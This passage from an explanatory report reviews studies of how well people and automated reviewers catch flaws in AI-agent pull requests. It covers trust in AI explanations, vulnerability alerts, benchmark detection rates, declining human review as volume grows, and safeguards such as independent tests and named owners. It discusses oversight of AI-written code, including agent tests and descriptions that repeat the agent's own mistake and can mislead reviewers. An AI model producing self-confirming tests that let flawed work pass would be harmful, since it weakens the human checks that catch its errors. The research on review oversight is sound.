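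Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 50% of the serious bugs in a program. An AI review mentions 40% of them, and the reviewer recognizes all of these as real. The total then depends on how many of the omitted bugs the reviewer still finds:

| Share of omitted bugs that the reviewer finds | Share of all serious bugs found |
|---|---|
| One in two, as when working alone | 70% |
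| One in six | 50% |
| One in ten | 46% |

The AI review helps the reviewer a lot in the first row, makes no difference in the second, and worsens the reviewer's performance in the third.

The result in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Perhaps the AI reviews mentioned few serious bugs, or mainly ones that the developers would have found anyway. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing how often people find the bugs that the AI review omits, with and without the review. The paper suggests using an automated review at the end of a manual one, which would let reviewers form their own view of the code first.

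### Explanations for the AI's advice

People may find it easier to judge whether an AI review's advice is right if the review explains its reasoning. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how explanations affect trust and agreement. They recruited 34 people who knew Python, including professional developers and students. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject nine pull requests from an open-source collection of algorithms, and GPT-4o gave a recommendation on each pull request.

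For three pull requests, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons. For the rest, the tool also highlighted the relevant code and showed a further explanation when participants moved the mouse over it.

| Shown with the recommendation | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Time per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.41 | 67% | 164 s |
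| Reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 s |
| Reasons and explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 s |

People gave the highest trust ratings in the condition with the most explanation but followed the advice most often when they saw only the reasons. However, the difference in how often they followed the advice between the two conditions with reasons wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to. All the written answers that questioned the AI's reasoning came from the condition with the most explanation.

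The experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch bad advice, because the AI never gave any. Its recommendation always matched the project's decision, so someone who followed it without reading the code would have had a perfect score. The 89% agreement could reflect good judgement or blind trust. An error in the randomization also made some pull requests appear more often in some conditions than in others, which could have affected the comparison. Gao and colleagues propose a further experiment with both correct and flawed recommendations.

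The times in the table suggest that people may have read the AI's text instead of some of the code. The reasons were 320 words long on average. At 240 words per minute, reading them takes 80 seconds, more than half of the average time in that condition. The further explanations added an average of 473 words, so reading everything would take about 200 seconds. That is longer than people spent on the whole review, so most of them can't have read it all. Those who saw only the recommendation took about as long as the others, although they had almost nothing to read apart from the code. The researchers didn't record where people looked, so this is a guess.

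### Vulnerability alerts in developers' own projects

Reviewers who know a project well may find it easier to judge an AI's warnings. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) had 17 Microsoft developers with a median of 11 years' experience try a vulnerability detection tool on projects they knew. The tool uses a small model to flag suspicious code, and GPT-4 then filters the alerts and explains them.

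The tool had looked promising on a benchmark of past vulnerabilities, where 80% of its alerts were correct, although it found only 32% of the vulnerabilities. But of the 51 alerts that the developers discussed from their own projects, they considered only 18% useful. About half of all the alerts arose because the tool lacked context. In one case, it warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious website, but the developer knew that the web address came from an internal database. Another 31% of alerts arose because the tool mistook harmless patterns for vulnerabilities, for example by treating ordinary text as a password.

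Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the gap partly to programming languages that were rare in the tool's training data and partly to benchmark examples that leave out the surrounding program. Vulnerabilities are probably also rarer in ordinary code than in a benchmark, so a larger share of the alerts are false, as happened with Reviewer B's rejections.

Knowing the code helped these developers dismiss warnings that would have looked convincing to an outsider. But their opinions were also the only standard for judging the alerts. If a developer dismissed a real vulnerability because they wrongly believed an input was safe, the alert would count as the tool's mistake.

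About 30% of the developers said they had lost trust in the tool after seeing many false alarms. The developers discussed 24 of its suggested repairs and called only a quarter of them useful. In one case, the tool's explanation warned against the insecure function `btoa`, but its suggested repair used the same function.

This exploratory study had no comparison group without the tool, and the total number of vulnerabilities in the projects was unknown. It therefore provides good evidence about the quality of the alerts but none about whether the tool raised the developers' detection rate.

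### What automated reviewers find in 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones find more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers pointed out half of these bugs before the projects merged the code. The rest became known after the merge, and the researchers traced the faulty lines back to the pull requests that introduced them.

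An AI agent reviews each pull request without being told that it contains a bug, and ranks its comments by severity. Three AI models then judge whether any comment identifies the known bug. The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its five top-ranked comments on each pull request identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards, an average of 71.9%. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 47.7%.

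None of these figures measures how often human reviewers catch bugs. Yang and colleagues selected the bugs by when people had found them, so human reviewers had caught all the bugs in the first half and none in the second. They write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, but this is because they took 500 of each kind. If they had taken 800 of the first kind and 200 of the second, the figure would have been 80%. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed.

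The paper also estimates that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1%, which is all of the first half plus 64.2% of the second. This assumes that reviewers who see AI comments would still find everything they had found without them. The experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* gives some reason to doubt that.

CRBugBench doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either. The agent with Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the benchmark checks only whether they include the known bug. The other comments could be false alarms or real problems that nobody had noticed, and a reviewer would have to tell them apart.

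Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from two large private code repositories. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. As with the vulnerability tool at Microsoft, the AI often lacked information about the surrounding program.

In an analysis of the leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both presented it as working as intended. A similar comment had misled the participant in the letter-pair experiment. A human reviewer and an AI reviewer who rely on the same description can therefore miss the same bug, so their agreement is weak evidence that the code is correct.

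## What the experiments imply for agent-written pull requests

Researchers could measure how well people review agents' work by seeding flaws in a coding agent's pull requests and counting how many the reviewers find. A search of the research literature in October 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist. Two experiments come close. Singh and colleagues had developers judge single revisions, some of them labelled as AI-written, and Bappy and colleagues watched developers check code that an agent had written for them. Neither experiment had participants review a whole pull request from an agent that someone else had directed.

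Field studies do cover real pull requests from agents, but there nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

### How an agent's pull request differs

| Difference from the experiments | Likely effect on detection | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects many files | Hinders it | Indirect: people accepted more wrong revisions of complex code |
| The agent also wrote the tests and description | Hinders it if they repeat the agent's mistake | Almost none: a wrong comment misled one participant |
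| The reviewer did not direct the work | Could go either way | No comparison |
| Reviewers have more pull requests to get through | Hinders it | None |
| A newer model wrote the code | Unclear | None |

The review experiments mostly used short pieces of code, such as files of about 77 lines or a single change of 160 lines. Whether agents' pull requests are longer than that depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests in public projects with 4,027 human ones. The median change was 52 lines for people, 63 for OpenAI's Codex and 495 for Anthropic's Claude Code.

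When a change affects many files, a flaw can depend on how those files interact. Suppose an agent moves a permission check out of the function that deletes a record and into the page that shows the delete button. Each file looks sensible on its own, but anyone who sends a request directly to the function can now delete the record. A reviewer has to consider both files together to notice this, and none of the experiments measured how often people do that.

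An agent that misunderstands its task can also repeat the mistake in its tests. Take the library with a loan period of 14 days, where a book is late from the day after its due date. An agent that gets the rule slightly wrong might submit this:

```python
def is_late(days_out):
    return days_out >= 14

def test_is_late():
    assert not is_late(13)
    assert is_late(14)
```

The test passes, and the agent's description, "Marks loans as late at 14 days", matches the code. But the code, test and description all come from the same misreading, so their agreement is no evidence that the program is right. The test could still help a careful reader, because the wrong rule is easier to see in `assert is_late(14)` than in `>=`. It is an open question whether this helps reviewers more than the agreement misleads them.

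A reviewer who did not direct the agent is less likely to share its misunderstanding, but also knows less about what the code is for. Participants in review experiments are in the same position and can't ask the author questions. This once made the experiments less realistic, but some reviewers at work now deal with authors who can't explain their changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who answered the question, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

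The experiments reproduce the volume of review work least well. Participants usually reviewed fewer than ten changes and had nothing else to do, while the median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends six to ten hours a week on reviews. Researchers could test the effect of volume by giving some people five pull requests and others 25 in one afternoon, with the same flawed pull request at the end of both sets.

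### The age of the models

Most of the experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, from OpenAI's Codex models of 2022 to GPT-4o. Figures for how often an assistant suggests flawed code go out of date as models change, but gaps in reviewers' knowledge and attention don't depend on which model wrote the code.

Findings about trust are harder to apply to agent-written pull requests, because trust depends on experience with the tool. Newer models write working code more often, which gives developers less reason to be careful, and the remaining mistakes are probably subtler. Both changes should lower the detection rate.

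A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean more flaws in the merged code, though. Suppose an older model puts flaws in 30 of 100 pull requests and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 12 get through. If a newer model puts flaws in 10 of 100, but they are so subtle that reviewers catch only 30%, 7 get through.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Reviewers can only find flaws in code they look at. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the review records of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by AI tools, and 16% had some human participation.

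In projects where Duma and colleagues had data on both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall rate of human review is therefore probably due more to the projects where agents work than to people neglecting agents' code.

The records also show only roughly who read the code. Duma and colleagues had to count a pull request as unreviewed if somebody approved it without a comment, but they counted a comment that said only "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review. The clearest difference was that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Someone who writes such an instruction may have studied the code closely or seen only that the check failed.

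Practice may have changed since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the level for human-written pull requests, about 14%. They warn that such results can reverse depending on how review is counted. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

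*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) illustrates the same problem with data from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few people who submit many AI-written changes with little review could produce this pattern.

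### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a mid-sized software company as the volume of pull requests grew. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

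| | Before or early in the rollout | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

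By the end, only about one pull request in five had a written comment from a human reviewer. This doesn't prove that reviewers missed more flaws, because approving sound code without comment is the right response. But a reviewer who finds a flaw will normally write something about it.

If people review a smaller share of pull requests, more flaws get through, even if reviewers are as good as ever at finding flaws in the code they read. Suppose 20 pull requests each contain a serious flaw, and a person who reviews one of them has a 50% chance of finding it. People would catch 10 flaws on average if they reviewed all 20 pull requests, but only about 7 if they reviewed 68% of them, chosen without regard to risk. Laboratory detection rates don't measure this effect because every participant is asked to review the code.

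### Why merge and revert rates don't measure detection

The company's merge rate stayed about the same, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is not evidence that reviewers found the same share of flaws as before.

A merge shows only that somebody accepted the change. The code may have been sound, or the reviewer may have missed a flaw. Rejections are just as ambiguous, because projects also turn down correct changes they don't need.

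A revert happens only when someone discovers a problem after the merge and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose two teams each receive 100 pull requests, 10 of them flawed. Team A's reviewers catch eight of the flawed pull requests and merge the other 92. Users run into both remaining flaws, and the team reverts those two changes. Team B's reviewers catch two and merge 98. Users run into two of the eight remaining flaws, and the team reverts those two changes. Both teams have a revert rate of about 2%, although Team A's reviewers caught 80% of the flaws and Team B's caught 20%.

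Revert rates are especially likely to miss vulnerabilities. An injectable query returns the right records until somebody attacks it, so nobody has a reason to revert it. When a company's output is growing quickly, the many new pull requests also lower the share that are reverted, as He and colleagues point out.

Kraishan found that revert rates varied a lot between agents. Within 90 days, projects reverted 6.1% of merged pull requests from Codex and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin, compared with 11.5% of those from humans. The differences could reflect the quality of the code, the tasks people gave each agent or how closely projects watched the results. Kraishan looked for reverts in the messages of later commits to the file each pull request had changed most, so some of them may have undone a different change to that file.

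Comparisons of flaws have a similar limitation. Kraishan searched the added code for patterns associated with eight types of vulnerability, such as passwords written into the program, and found at least one match in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Such a search can find a query built by joining strings, but not a missing check, such as the server-name check that every participant forgot in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment. The matches are also unconfirmed, and the analysis includes code that projects did not accept.

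*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects. It found that the agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the merged code, although people used the agents mainly for repetitive, well-defined tasks.

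The number of flaws that get through review indicates little about how well reviewers detect them. Five flaws get through whether reviewers catch 5 of 10 in people's pull requests or 15 of 20 in agents', although the detection rate is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second. The two comparisons also don't fully confirm each other, because both use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests that were mostly opened in 2025.

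### What reviewers say they do

Of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% said they required more evidence to approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. When asked what evidence would be enough, 55.2% chose reasoning through critical cases themselves for AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written code, which makes sense if the agent wrote the tests.

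Some records of real reviews are consistent with these answers. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion between reviewers and authors when the code was AI-generated, though He and colleagues found no such difference. More discussion may mean reviewers found more flaws or the code was harder to understand.

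The survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that reviewers can't always meet their own standard. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% of respondents said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Overly large changes had become more frequent according to 60% of respondents and less frequent according to 13%. For subtly incorrect code, the figures were 40% and 26%. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the change.

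The findings of the two surveys can both be true, because a reviewer may want more evidence for each AI-written change and have less time to get it. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues showed that such descriptions can be wrong.

Newman and colleagues also found that 71% of respondents had shifted their attention towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees were comfortable with this shift because they trusted automated reviewers to catch small defects. But most of the flaws in the experiments were in single lines, such as a wrong comparison or a weak hash function. If reviewers at work no longer read line by line, the experiments probably overstate how many of these flaws they would find, and catching them depends more on the automated reviewer.

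### Combining a human and an automated reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same flaws. Suppose a team receives 200 pull requests, 20 of which have a serious flaw. A human reviewer misses 10 of the flaws, and an automated reviewer misses 8.

If the misses are independent, the automated reviewer catches 60% of the 10 flaws the human missed, the same rate as for any other flaws, and the other 4 get through. If the misses overlap completely, the 8 flaws that the automated reviewer missed are all among the human's 10, so the human catches none of them and all 8 get through.

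| Relation between the misses | Caught by at least one reviewer | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 4 |
| Completely overlapping | 12 | 8 |

If each of the two reviewers tended to catch the flaws the other missed, fewer than 4 flaws could get past both. But some flaws are hard for everyone to find, which raises the number.

AI reviewers tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested several of them on 265 changes that introduced a vulnerability. Grok 4.6 found 207 of the vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Sol 202 and GLM 5.3 198. If their misses were independent, these three together would have missed only three or four, but all the tested agents together missed 23. Adding more AI reviewers therefore helps less than their individual detection rates suggest.

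There is less evidence on whether people and AI reviewers miss the same bugs. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested was about a fifth less likely to find bugs that people had missed before the merge than bugs that people had caught, which hints at some overlap. If the same proportion held for the automated reviewer in the example, about 5 flaws would get through, which is closer to the number expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent than if they overlapped completely. This is only a rough guide, because the two sets of bugs may differ in other ways.

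The calculation also assumes that the automated review doesn't distract the human reviewer from the flaws it misses. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but 46% said that at least half the time they relied on it, they worried their own review was insufficient. Respondents who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

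Two reviewers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each wrongly flags 10% of the 180 sound pull requests. If their errors are independent, the two together wrongly flag about 34. With the 16 flaws they catch, that makes about 50 warnings, of which only about a third are justified.

### Four safeguards

**Asking reviewers to look for security problems** has the best experimental support. It roughly tripled detection in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, but its effect on agents' pull requests and on false alarms is unknown. Participants also received the instruction only once, and reviewers who see the same reminder on every pull request may stop noticing it. Teams could reserve the reminder for code that handles passwords, permissions or outside input.

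**Smaller changes** have indirect support. Reviewers in earlier experiments did better on smaller changes and accepted fewer wrong revisions when the code was simple. But those experiments compared different pieces of code. None tested whether reviewers find more of the same flaws when one large change is split into several pull requests. Splitting could even hide a flaw like the misplaced permission check if one reviewer sees the check removed and another sees it added back in the wrong place. Splitting works best when each part makes sense on its own. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks overly large or complex pull requests, and 11% ranked it among the two most helpful measures.

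There is good reason to expect **independent tests** to help human reviewers, but no experiment directly shows that they do. Someone who writes tests from the library's rules, without reading the agent's code, would include `assert not is_late(14)`, and the faulty program would fail that test. The hidden attacks that Biolo and colleagues use to expose fake fixes work on the same principle. A second AI model could write the tests, but it may copy the first agent's mistake if it works from that agent's description. Reviewers can also add a few tests of their own for the cases that worry them most.

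There is no experimental evidence that **naming a responsible person** helps find more flaws, but reviewers want one. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for human-written ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which appears to draw on the same survey, respondents were more willing to spend time on an agent's work if somebody would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge.

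Putting a person's name on an agent's pull request may achieve little by itself, because that person could approve the work without reading it. Requiring them to review and explain the code before anyone else reviews it is more promising. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents chose self-review before submission as one of the two most helpful measures, more than chose any other. Researchers could test this requirement by randomly assigning some developers to explain an agent's change in writing before submitting it, then counting how many seeded flaws they find.
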